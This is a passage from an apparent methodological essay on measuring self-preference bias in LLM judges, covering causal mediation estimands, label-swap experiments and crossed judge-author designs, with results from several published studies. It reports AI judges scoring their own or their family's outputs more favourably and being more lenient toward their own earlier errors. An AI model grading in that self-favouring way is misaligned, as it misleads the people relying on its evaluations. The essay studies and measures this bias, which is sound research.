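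Telling the judge whether the answer is correct would block this inference, but according to Aklin and colleagues, the resulting drop in the label effect includes any interaction between the label and the correctness information as well as the part due to inference. They therefore add an experiment in which separate respondents guess the candidate's party without choosing a candidate. A judge could make the equivalent guess about quality in a fresh session. Separating inference from favouritism would still require the standard mediation assumptions.

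### When style and quality come in the same text

In blind grading, giving the other author's text the judge's style while keeping its quality fixed is harder than changing a label, because rewording the text may change both its style and its quality.

Authorship produces the stylistic trace, which affects the verdict and is often correlated with quality. Statisticians call such a variable an exposure-induced confounder. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* explains, in a medical setting, that ignoring the variable leaves the mediator and the outcome confounded, but that adjusting for it as if it were an ordinary confounder is also wrong, because the treatment affects it. Adjusting for style is especially bad when studying a judge, because the direct effect of authorship in blind grading is the effect of the stylistic trace, and comparing only answers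 with the same style removes that effect.

A researcher who ignores the trace can misestimate the direct effect. In the earlier example with headings, the judge's model used them equally often in good and bad answers. Suppose instead that headings appear in 90 percent of its good answers and 60 percent of its bad ones, and that they raise the chance of approval by 0.10 without improving the answer. The other author writes fewer good answers, so the formula gives more weight to the bad answers from the judge's model, which implicitly lowers the share with headings from 81 to 75 percent. But changing the quality of an answer wouldn't remove its headings, so the formula understates the direct effect by 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006.

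That error is negligible, but it would be larger with a stronger trace or a wider gap in quality, and its direction would reverse if the judge's model were the weaker author. If headings also improve the answer, even perfect records of them don't generally show how much of their effect runs through quality. Andrews and Didelez note that assuming linear relationships, so that authorship changes the trace by the same amount on every question, avoids this problem. That assumption seems doubtful for language models, which format a recipe and a proof differently.

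The nearest human parallel may be research on social inequality. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* observes that socio-economic circumstances affect almost every aspect of life and therefore influence most confounders. Authorship similarly affects almost every feature of a text, so if a feature influences both an answer's quality and the verdict, researchers should usually assume that authorship influences that feature too.

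### Unequal authors and changing opponents

Overlap is easy to check, and it is often poor when one author is much stronger. Suppose both authors answer 500 questions, and the judge's model gets 98 percent right while the other author gets 50 percent right. The natural direct effect at the other author's quality then puts half its weight on how the judge treats its own wrong answers, and there are only ten of them. If the judge approves about 45 percent of them, those ten answers alone give the direct effect a standard error of about 0.08. They are also likely to be answers to unusually hard questions, where the judge's competence is most in doubt.

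A researcher can limit the comparison to quality levels that both authors reach, but the result then applies only to those levels. A finer quality scale worsens overlap and a coarser one worsens consistency, so no scale is best for both.

Comparing answers in pairs adds another complication. Roytburg and colleagues write the judge's preference as a function of the question and both answers, so the verdict on one answer isn't defined until we know its opponent. A good answer may win 90 percent of the time against a bad one and half the time against another good one. If the judge's own answers face weaker opponents than the other author's do, the mediation formula will count part of the resulting advantage as bias.

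One solution is to compare each author's answer with the same third answer. In a direct contest between the two authors, the baseline is simpler. If the other author had written both answers and they were equally good, each should win half the time, averaged over both presentation orders. The direct effect is then the win rate of the judge's own answers against equally good ones, minus 0.5. Rankings of many answers also depend on the opponents, since a judge can't move its own answer up without moving another one down.

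### Interventional effects

Because cross-world independence is so hard to defend, statisticians have proposed effects that don't require it. An interventional effect replaces the quality the other author would reach on each particular question with a random draw from that author's results on questions of the same kind. The effect then depends on the verdicts the judge's model would receive if its answers had the other author's mix of good and bad, assigned at random within each kind of question.

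In the version of the worked example with tables, the natural direct effect is 0.16 and the interventional direct effect is 0.10. Each is the correct answer to its own question. They differ because the interventional effect assigns quality at random, which breaks the link between the other author's bad answers and the table questions. If authorship doesn't affect any confounder of quality and verdict, the mediation formula gives the interventional effect without any cross-world assumption. If a stylistic trace of authorship is such a confounder and has been measured, a different formula can still recover the interventional effect, but the direct and indirect parts may no longer add up to the ordinary total effect.

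Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, objects that these effects may not describe mediation. On this view, an indirect effect should be zero whenever no individual has one, but interventional effects can be nonzero in that case. For example, a judge might reward quality on half of the questions, where both authors write equally good answers. On the other half, the judge's model writes a good answer and the other author a bad one, but the judge can't tell them apart and gives the same verdict either way. Authorship then doesn't change the verdict by changing quality on any question. But the authors' overall shares of good answers differ by 50 percentage points, and random draws spread that difference over all questions, including the half where the judge responds to quality. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 =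 0.25.

Here the researcher could remove the false effect by recording the two kinds of question and drawing within each. Miles's own counterexample can produce a false effect arbitrarily close to the same 0.25. There, the variable that matters is a consequence of the treatment, like the stylistic trace, and drawing within its levels doesn't solve the problem.

Miles quotes VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who argued that this would happen only in "extremely unusual settings", where the treatment changes the mediator for one group of people and the mediator changes the outcome for an entirely separate group. Miles replies that ruling out complete separation still doesn't guarantee that the effect has the right sign. Their argument is also less reassuring for LLM judges than for patients, because although complete separation is unlikely, a judge may well be least sensitive to quality on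 the hard questions where the two authors' answers differ most, which is a milder form of the same pattern.

Interventional effects are still useful for some practical purposes. A developer can use them to estimate how a judge would filter a batch with a different proportion of good answers, without knowing what would have happened on each question.

### Separable effects

Robins and colleagues prefer to divide the treatment itself into parts. Their example is a trial of giving up smoking, with high blood pressure as the mediator and heart attacks as the outcome. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. The direct effect of smoking is then the effect of a nicotine-free cigarette compared with no cigarette. This definition doesn't require setting anyone's blood pressure, and a new trial can check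 the answer once nicotine-free cigarettes exist.

When the judge can see the author's name, authorship separates easily into the name and the text. Separating the text into style and quality is harder, because it requires an answer in the judge's style with the quality of the other author's work. One could have the other author solve a problem and the judge's model write up the solution. This works only if the write-up changes nothing that the criteria reward, so it fails if the judge's model corrects a mistake or explains a step more clearly.

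If nobody can produce these mixed answers, separable effects help less. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) shows that unmeasured confounding of the mediator and the outcome leaves separable effects undetermined too, with the same range of possible values as the natural effects. Redefining the effect therefore doesn't remove the confounding by competence.

### Bounds without the cross-world assumption

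An analyst can also keep the natural effects, drop only cross-world independence and accept a range instead of a single number. In the worked example, the other author's answers are bad on half of the questions, and the judge would approve a bad answer of its own on 45 percent of questions. These two groups overlap on between 0 and 45 percent of all questions, since they might share no questions or the second might lie entirely within the first. For good answers, the corresponding figures are 50 and 75 percent, so the overlap is between 25 and 50 percent. Adding the two overlaps gives the rate at which the judge would approve its own answers if they had the other author's quality, which is between 0.25 and 0.95. Subtracting the approval rate of the other author's actual answers, 0.50, gives a natural direct effect between −0.25 and 0.45.

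More data of the same kind would not narrow this range, which includes both a strong bias against the judge's own answers and a bias nearly three times the total gap. The estimate of 0.10 is precise only because it relies on the cross-world assumption. Robins and colleagues describe these bounds as sharp, meaning that the true effect could lie at either end, but Breum and colleagues show that the bounds are valid but not always sharp. The bounds also assume that nothing confounds quality and verdict for either author, so they too fail if hard questions make the judge less reliable.

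### Single-world mixtures

Nabi and Benkeser show how a susceptibility marker would let us rewrite the natural effects without combining two worlds. The marker is a characteristic that exists before treatment and indicates what the mediator would be under one of the treatments. In a vaccine trial, it would identify the people who would catch the disease if unvaccinated. The marker works only if everyone with it would become infected if unvaccinated, and nobody without it would become infected, vaccinated or not. This implies that the vaccine never causes an infection. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that such conditions are plausible in most settings.

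For a judge, the marker would be whether the other author answers a question well. Taken literally, the conditions would mean that the judge's model never succeeds where the other author fails, which is unrealistic for two models with different strengths. But medical researchers use these conditions to infer a value they can't observe, and here the researcher can observe it by running the other author and grading its answer.

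The natural direct effect then depends on two groups of questions. The researcher needs the judge's approval rate for its own good answers where the other author's answer was good, and for its own bad answers where the other author's answer was bad. In the example with tables, these rates are 0.75 and 0.57. Each group contains half of the questions, so the average is 0.66, the correct value that the mediation formula did not give.

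This makes the cross-world assumption less of a problem for judges than for patients, even when style and quality are properties of the same text. The method still requires that, within each group, nothing confounds the relationship between the quality of the judge's answers and its verdicts. In the example with easy and hard questions, the method would give a direct effect of 0.16 for an unbiased judge.

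### Which way the errors go

The table covers estimates of the natural direct effect from the mediation formula.

| Assumption | Likely violation with a judge | Error in the estimated direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | One quality score covers answers that the judge treats differently | No general direction |
| Consistency, in pairwise grading | The two authors' answers face different opponents | Too high if the judge's own answers face weaker ones |
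| Sequential ignorability, first step | The authors answered different questions | Too high if the judge's model got questions on which the judge approves more answers of any quality |
| Sequential ignorability, second step | The judge is less able to tell good from bad on questions that its own model answers badly | Too high if it then approves more bad answers and fewer good ones, and the other author's failures are less concentrated on those questions |
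| No confounder that authorship affects | Good answers contain more of a style that the judge likes | Too low if the judge's model is the stronger author, too high if it is the weaker |
| Overlap | A strong author writes very few bad answers | Imprecise, with no general direction |
| Cross-world independence | The other author fails mostly where the judge is most lenient towards its own bad answers | Too low, and too high under the opposite pattern |

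## Experiments that change only the stated author

A label swap shows a judge the same text twice and changes only the stated author. If t is the text, the effect of the label on the verdict is

E[Y(own label, t)] − E[Y(other label, t)]

This is a controlled direct effect, because the researcher fixes the text and, with it, both quality and the stylistic trace.

Because only the stated author changes, these experiments don't need to measure quality or adjust for the judge's competence. A judge that can't tell whether a proof is valid has the same difficulty under both labels. The effect can still vary from text to text, so an average describes only texts like those in the experiment.

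### Crossing the real author with the stated one

The two-by-two version of the design takes texts from two sources and shows each text under both labels. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, applied it to 150 health questions, with answers from health professionals and from GPT-4o. The labels described each answer as human-authored or AI-generated. Eight LLM judges and 40 people rated how far they trusted the answers, on a five-point scale. The people's average ratings were:

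| Real author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The label effect (across each row) is 0.11 for the professionals' answers and 0.14 for GPT-4o's. The text effect (down each column) is 0.25 under the human label and 0.22 under the AI label. The interaction is only 0.03, so the label had a similar effect on both kinds of answer.

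A study with only true labels would have compared 3.67 with 3.78 and found a small advantage of 0.11 for GPT-4o. That figure combines a gain of 0.25 from the text with a loss of 0.14 from the label. The gain from the text may reflect better answers from GPT-4o rather than bias.

All eight LLM judges likewise gave higher ratings to answers under the human label, and higher ratings to GPT-4o's answers whatever the label. To find out which label had the larger effect, Sun and colleagues added a placebo, the meaningless source "[TAG]". Ratings under this placebo were closer to those under the human label, which suggests that the AI label lowers trust more than the human label raises it.

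They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in six open-weight models. Per unit of text, the models gave more attention to the label than to the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the placebo often received the most attention, although it contained no information about the author. Sun and colleagues treat attention as a correlate of the label effect, not an explanation of it.

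Other tasks give different results. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three LLMs to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People rated the fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when told a human had written them and 2.53 when told an AI had. The LLMs' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels after correction for multiple comparisons.

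Both studies included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference in task probably explains much of the contrast. Someone who can't check a medical claim has some reason to consider who made it, whereas a fallacy is visible in the comment itself.

Labels can also make judges disagree with one another. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 assessments of statements on social, political and health topics from four models. The models agreed closely when the prompt named no source, but this agreement broke down when it named one.

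### When the label is a model's name

Self-preference concerns the narrower contrast between the judge's own name and a rival's. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts, one per title. The same models then voted for the best post under each title, with the posts shown without names, with the true names and with two sets of false names.

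Claude chose its own posts 47 percent of the time without names, 60 percent under its own name and 18 percent under Gemini's. Gemini, by contrast, chose its own posts less often under its own name (11 percent) than without names (45 percent) or under Claude's name (51 percent).

Gemini's votes are hard to explain as self-preference, because all three judges in this experiment tended to favour the name "Claude" and penalise the name "Gemini". A model's name lets a judge recognise its own work, but it also carries a reputation. Showing the true names raised Claude's share of its own votes by 13 points and its share of ChatGPT's votes by 11. Most of Claude's apparent favouritism towards its own name may therefore come from a good reputation that ChatGPT also recognises.

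Another weakness of the votes is that each judge picked one winner from three posts and all three names changed together, so a post could gain votes because a competitor had received an unpopular name. When the judges instead scored coherence, informativeness and conciseness, the largest shift was about 12 points out of 100, compared with up to 50 points in the votes. Ten titles are also a small sample of blog posts.

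A different design can remove the effect of reputation by changing what the judge is told about itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to assess a job candidate who praised one model and was dismissive of another. When the prompt identified the judge as ChatGPT, the candidate who praised GPT scored 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini scored 4.98. When the prompt identified the judge as Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12.

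The gap moved by about 0.25 in favour of whichever model GPT-4o was told it was. Reputation can't explain this, because the names in the candidates' profiles stayed the same. However, the experiment concerns praise for a model, not work written by one.

Lehr and colleagues also found that GPT-4o strongly associated its own name with positive words on the public website. Through the programming interface that most researchers use, the association was at chance level, apparently because the model had no information about which model it was. Adding the line "You are ChatGPT" restored the preference. A judge may therefore fail to recognize that work labeled with its name is its own, and a researcher could mistake that failure for impartiality.

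### Labels that name nobody

Chae and colleagues avoided both problems by describing work only as "your own selection" or as the selection of "another language model". Each of their ten models made 30 selections of story constraints, and the same models then judged all 300 on originality, coherence, how much the constraints depended on one another, and whether they were likely to lead to a story worth telling.

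The ready-made constraints removed each model's wording but not its pattern of choices. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the right model 51 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. A judge could in principle have favoured its own selections because of this pattern.

In the blind experiment, each judge scored every selection three times, for 9,000 runs in all. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others' and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 above. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 below, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 0.90 below. These gaps partly reflect quality, since nearly every judge gave high scores to the selections by Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5.

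Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for each judge's severity and for how well each model's selections scored in general. The remaining advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.181 points, which fell to 0.003 when they left out the two undiscriminating judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

Judges that barely distinguish between selections can appear to favour their own because the regression assumes that a poor selection loses the same number of points with every judge. Suppose a judge gives everything a 6, and its own selections are poor enough that the other judges take off a point. The regression predicts that it will give its own selections a 5, so the actual score of 6 looks like a point of favouritism.

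This is a good reason to distrust the +0.181, but the +0.003 is an average over judges that differ widely, so it doesn't rule out blind self-preference. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, the confidence interval for the average ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The top of that range is about as large as the effect they later found for labels.

In the label experiment, the self-label raised the average score by 0.43 compared with the other-label, and the increase was almost the same whether or not the label was true (the interaction was −0.01). All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label, but they differed in how these scores compared with their blind ones. Six of the ten are shown here:

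| Judge | "Your own selection", change from blind score | "Another language model", change from blind score | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

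Six of the ten judges, including the first two in the table, both raised scores under the self-label and lowered them under the other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores under the self-label, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered them under the other-label.

The right-hand column is more reliable than the two before it. In the published example prompts, the labelled version includes the detail that the selector had chosen the constraints as the most useful for a single story, which the blind version leaves out. That detail could move scores under both labels, and might be why Llama 4 Maverick's scores fell under both. It can't explain the gap between the labels, because both labelled prompts contain it.

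### What the matching removed

Under the same label, the judges gave their own and other models' selections almost identical scores. This isn't evidence that they had no preference for their own choices, because each judge had already scored the paired selections similarly in the blind experiment, within 0.25 points overall and 1 point on each criterion.

Suppose a judge adds half a point to every selection it made because those selections match its own taste. One of them deserves 4.0 and receives 4.5. The matching procedure pairs it with another model's selection that received 4.5 and deserved it. When the judge scores the two again under the same label, both get about 4.5. The difference is about zero, even though the judge favours its own selections by half a point.

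The near-identical scores therefore show that the matching worked, and Chae and colleagues use them for that purpose. Only the blind experiment can provide evidence about a preference based on the selections themselves. This objection does not apply to the label effect of 0.43, which was measured by comparing each selection with itself.

A follow-up with 90 research proposals tested whether the label effect extends to ordinary prose. Another model first rewrote the proposals to make their styles more alike. On a ten-point scale, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Simple favouritism should have raised all three. The label may instead have changed what the judges inferred about the proposals, for instance that the ideas were more original and harder to carry out.

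### Names in a filename

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov tested a label that a judge could easily ignore, a filename such as "Document_from_Claude.md". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. In the first study, they read four texts by Popov under six filenames, for 10,944 verdicts. In the second, they read 90 texts under eight filenames, for another 25,920 verdicts. Models from the same three families had written these texts from 30 briefs.

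The second study is especially useful because it uses the same judges and documents to measure both preference for the text and preference for the label.

| Judge | Advantage of its own family's text, with no author named | Advantage of its own family's name over a rival's, on its own family's text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.338 | +0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.281 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.551 | +0.157 |

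The middle column shows the score a judge gave its own family's texts minus the score predicted from the judge's severity and the quality of that family's writing. Popov estimated severity and quality from pairs in which the judge and the writer came from different families. The difference can include differences in taste, so it may not all be bias. The right-hand column needs no prediction because it compares verdicts on the same text.

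For GPT-6.1 Sol, the effect of the text was almost 19 times that of the label. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked down its own family's texts, but its label effect was indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 4 Argon favoured both its own family's texts and its own family's label, and the effect of the text was about three and a half times as large. A label swap alone would have made the first two judges look close to neutral.

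The texts by Popov show how an average can hide large label effects. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.10 lower, on average, under Claude's name than under a rival's. The effects on the individual texts were:

- sample exam answer: +0.75
- teaching assignment: −0.09
- article about chess: −0.49
- book extract: −0.56

Popov collected 152 verdicts for each text and filename, so random variation between runs can't account for differences of this size. The differences are also large compared with the 1.9-point gap between the judge's highest and lowest average scores for the four texts.

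The judge's frequent use of a few scores may partly explain why the stated author affects some texts more than others. Three values, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8, made up 76 percent of Claude Sonnet 5.5's verdicts. The exam answer averaged 3.56 with no author in the filename and 4.25 with Claude's name. An average of 4.25 would result if about three quarters of the verdicts were 4.5 and the rest 3.5. A small bias could change the score a lot for a text near the border between two common scores, but hardly change it for another text.

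Popov also calculated how much of the variation due to labels was the same for every document. On the model-written texts, this consistent part was about 64 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 63 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, but only 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Subtracting the average label effect would leave most of the label variation in Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores. Averaging over many documents might rank models fairly, but it would not correct the score of a single paper that had changed because of its filename.

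The effect of a stated author also depends on how the document reaches the judge. Popov had to include the filename in the prompt because the service removed the names of uploaded files. In a small check with the exam answer, Claude's name raised the score by 0.69 in the original set-up, made almost no difference when a Claude agent passed the text to the judge, and lowered the score by 0.28 when the judge opened a file. The check covered only one document and one judge, but it gives reason not to treat a label effect as a fixed property of the model.

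### What a label swap identifies

A label swap identifies the effect of a particular label, as worded and placed, for the texts in the experiment. This is the right quantity for a system that shows the judge names, or one that asks a model to improve a draft and tells it that the draft is its own. The layout of a conversation can also imply authorship. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, and Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models were more lenient towards the same error or action when it appeared in their own earlier turn than in the user's message.

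A label swap can't separate favouritism from the use of a name as evidence of quality, but removing the label removes both influences.

In blind grading, any bias comes from the stylistic trace, which a label swap holds constant. Suppose a judge adds half a point whenever a text is in its own style. It gives one of its own answers 6.5 under its own name and 6.5 under a rival's. Both scores include the extra half point, so subtracting one from the other gives a label effect of zero. The medical judges that Ansari and colleagues tested came close to this pattern, since naming the authors barely changed the judges' preference for their own answers.

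A null result can also be misleading about the effect of stated authorship. The judge may not identify the name as its own, or may overlook it in a filename, and effects on different documents may cancel out. It could also recognise its own writing and disregard a false label. The two-by-two design can detect this last problem, because the label would then affect the judge's own texts differently from texts by others.

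A large gap between labels also doesn't show that a judge favors its own work in blind grading. In the experiments by Chae and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest gap, yet in blind grading it scored its own selections almost a point below the other models'.

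## Comparing the verdicts of different judges on the same answer

In blind grading, researchers can easily have different judges grade the same text, although they can't change the author without changing the text. If a judge gives its own answer an 8 and another judge gives the same answer a 7, quality can't explain the difference, because there is only one answer. But the first judge may be more lenient with everyone. To rule that out, researchers use a crossed design, in which every judge grades answers by every author.

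### Judge effect, author effect and interaction

Let V(j, c) be judge j's average verdict on the answers of author c. We can split it into four parts:

V(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j, c)

μ is the overall average. The judge effect a(j) is how lenient judge j is compared with the rest of the panel. The author effect b(c) is how well author c's answers do with the panel as a whole, which depends largely on their quality. The interaction γ(j, c) is the extra credit that judge j gives author c beyond what the other terms predict. By convention, the judge effects and the author effects each average zero, and so do the interactions of any one judge or any one author.

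Comparing one judge's scores for two authors' answers removes the judge term a(j). The author term b(c) remains, so a preference for better answers can look like bias. If two judges score the same author's answers, the difference between their scores excludes b(c), and therefore the effect of quality, but still includes a(j). Subtracting one judge's difference between the two authors from the other judge's difference removes both terms and leaves only the interaction between judge and author.

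*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) contains a small example, in which two models graded each other's answers and their own under a rubric:

| Judge | Answers by GPT-5.6 Luna | Answers by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Luna gave higher scores than Sonnet to both authors' answers, by 0.013 for its own and 0.022 for Sonnet's, or 0.0175 on average. This difference makes Luna seem to favour itself and Sonnet seem hard on itself. After we correct for it, each judge's advantage for its own answers is −0.0045, which is practically zero. The two corrected figures had to be equal because a table with two judges and two authors contains only one independent interaction, so we can't tell whether both judges are slightly harsh on themselves or one is twice as harsh and the other neutral.

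The double comparison equals the total effect of authorship on the judge's verdict minus the total effect of the same change of author on an outside judge's verdict. In the original worked example, the judge's total effect was 0.16. Suppose an outside judge approves 70 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones, whoever wrote them. It will approve 58 percent of the first judge's answers and 50 percent of the rival's, a total effect of 0.08. The double comparison is therefore 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, which equals the natural direct effect at the judge's own quality.

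This works because the outside judge favours neither author and responds to quality just as the first judge does when judging the rival's answers. If the outside judge were more accurate, approving 80 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones, its total effect would be 0.12 and the estimated bias would fall to 0.04.

### Four model families and 9,312 judgments

Awuni and colleagues applied the crossed design to four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 questions, each of four judges compared all six pairs of families in both presentation orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

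In each comparison, the judge distributes one point between two answers, with half a point each for a tie. Every family meets the three others, so a judge's average levels of support for the four families always add up to 2. Because this total is the same for every judge, the judge effect is zero by construction, and it is enough to compare judges on the same family's answers.

The naive statistic instead subtracts a judge's average support for the other three families from its support for its own, P. Since the judge's total support is fixed, the difference equals (4P − 2)/3, which is a rescaled win rate and uses no information from other judges. In the model above, it equals 4/3 × (b + γ), so it rises with the strength of the family's answers. The corrected statistic subtracts the other judges' average support for the same family from P, which gives 4/3 × γ.

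| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Naive statistic | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The naive values for Gemma and Llama follow from the formula, and small discrepancies are due to rounding. The naive statistic has a 0.95 correlation with answer strength. It made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi impartial, but the corrected lift is the same for both. Their naive scores differ only because Qwen writes the strongest answers of the four families and Yi the weakest.

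The average corrected lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Part of this lift comes from the other judges, because each favoured its own family at the others' expense. With no family preference, average support would be 0.5 everywhere. A family's own judge gave it 0.551 on average, about 5 points more, while the other judges gave it 0.483, about 1.7 points less. The factor of 4/3 reflects this lower support from the other judges. The 5 points, rather than the 6.7, measure how far a judge departs from a neutral one.

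Awuni and colleagues also report that the effect remains after controlling for quality. When they added measures of answer strength, length and other features to a logistic regression, the coefficient for a shared family rose from 0.270 to 0.301. On 248 pairs for which two human annotators had agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict raised the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. These results are weaker support than they seem, because all four judges graded every pair, so whether a judge shares a family with an answer is uncorrelated with the answer's features. Controlling for quality could therefore hardly have lowered the coefficient, whatever caused the effect. (A small rise is normal when a useful predictor is added to a logistic regression.) A more informative test would be whether the annotators agree with the same-family judge or with the other judges when these disagree.

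The lift is also diluted because the judges were sensitive to the order of the answers. In 55.4 percent of cases, a judge picked different winners in the two orders, and the analysis counts these cases as ties. Random indecision can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time will contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. On the pairs where the order made no difference, the lift was 21.1 points. This figure leaves out most of the verdicts of the Gemma judge, which reversed itself 78.8 percent of the time, so it isn't a corrected estimate.

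### Eight judges ranking eight medical answers

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues used rankings. Its main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank that the seven outside judges give an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. Each judge uses every rank from 1 to 8 exactly once, so leniency doesn't affect this measure either.

Differences between judges' raw scores also reflect how strict each judge is in general. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the outside judges did, but ranked the same answers 2.22 places higher. It seems to be a strict marker that is less strict with its own answers, so raw scores alone would have made it look self-critical.

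All eight judges had a positive Answer Rank Bias, from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average of +1.22. Removing the five scoring criteria barely changed the average (+1.26, on 100 of the questions). The average was smaller in simulated patient consultations, between +0.53 and +0.62 depending on conversation length.

When the judges saw the authors' names, the gap fell by 0.094 places from an average of 1.24 on the same questions, so about 92 percent of it remained. After correction for multiple tests, only Claude Opus 5's fall was statistically significant.

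The rank measure overstates how far a judge moves its own answer. Suppose each of the eight judges places its own answer d places higher than a neutral judge would. To make room, it has to push the other seven answers down by d places in total, or d/7 each on average. An answer therefore sits d places too high in its own judge's ranking and d/7 places too low in the average outside ranking. The difference between the two is

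d + d/7 = 8d/7

An average of 1.22 thus corresponds to a lift of about 1.07 places. The same arithmetic gives the factor of 4/3 with four families, and the inflation shrinks as the panel grows.

The correction is small for the average but matters more for the judges with the smallest effects. A perfectly neutral judge on this panel would still show a bias of roughly +0.15, nearly half of the +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B, because the outside judges would still push its answers down. They are unlikely to push all answers down equally. A judge that moves its own answer up overtakes the answers just above it, so the weak Qwen answers are probably pushed down less than average and the strong Claude Opus 5 answers more.

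The panel had two models from each of four companies, and judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average mixes a model's treatment of its own answers with its treatment of its sibling's, but the two published averages allow a rough separation. Let A be how much higher a model ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and B how much higher it ranks its sibling's. The family result gives (A + B)/2 = 1.27. The main measure compares a model's ranking of its own answer with the rankings of all seven other judges, including its sibling, so A − B/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives A ≈ 1.39 and B ≈ 1.16. If both averages weight the eight models equally, these judges favoured their sibling's answers almost as much as their own, and most of what the study calls self-preference is family preference.

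### A regression anchored to human scores

The previous two studies compare judges with one another. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compare them with people. They model the score that judge j gives an answer as

score = α + δ(j) + β(j) × S + γ(j) × own + λ × family + η + error

S is the average score from three human raters. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. δ(j) is the judge's leniency, and η accounts for differences between the criteria, such as helpfulness and conciseness. γ(j) is the judge's self-bias, and λ is the family bias, which differs between families.

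The slope β(j) lets judges differ in how sharply they distinguish between answers. Without it, a judge that hardly distinguishes between them can seem to favour its own work, as in the blind experiment by Chae and colleagues. In an illustration by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, a judge has a slope of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25. When the human score for an answer is 0.5, this judge gives it 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 otherwise.

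In this study, nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models graded the 5,364 answers on six criteria. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B had a negative self-bias, largely because it marked down the faithfulness of its own answers. Judges from the GPT and Claude families also favoured other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02.

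Reading γ(j) as bias requires assuming that the human scores measure quality without bias and that judges and people share any other preferences. Spiliopoulou and colleagues give the example of a judge that rewards length more than people do but writes short answers. It would score its own answers lower for being short, which could hide a real self-bias. They checked for this by adding length to the regression, which left the estimates virtually unchanged, but many other stylistic features could cause the same problem.

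The regression also assumes that a judge adds the same amount to its own good and bad answers. In the worked example, the judge adds 0.05 to its good answers and 0.15 to its bad ones. With equal numbers of answers from both authors, the regression estimate would be about 0.09, which lies between the two natural direct effects and hides the fact that the bias mainly favors the judge's own bad answers.

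The main findings held up when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the straight line with a curve, removed the weakest models or used scores from other LLM judges in place of human ones. I am less confident about the smaller effects. The researchers count a bias as significant if a 90 percent confidence interval excludes zero, so with nine judges we should expect about one false alarm. They also calculate standard errors without accounting for the tendency of an answer's scores on six criteria to rise and fall together, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

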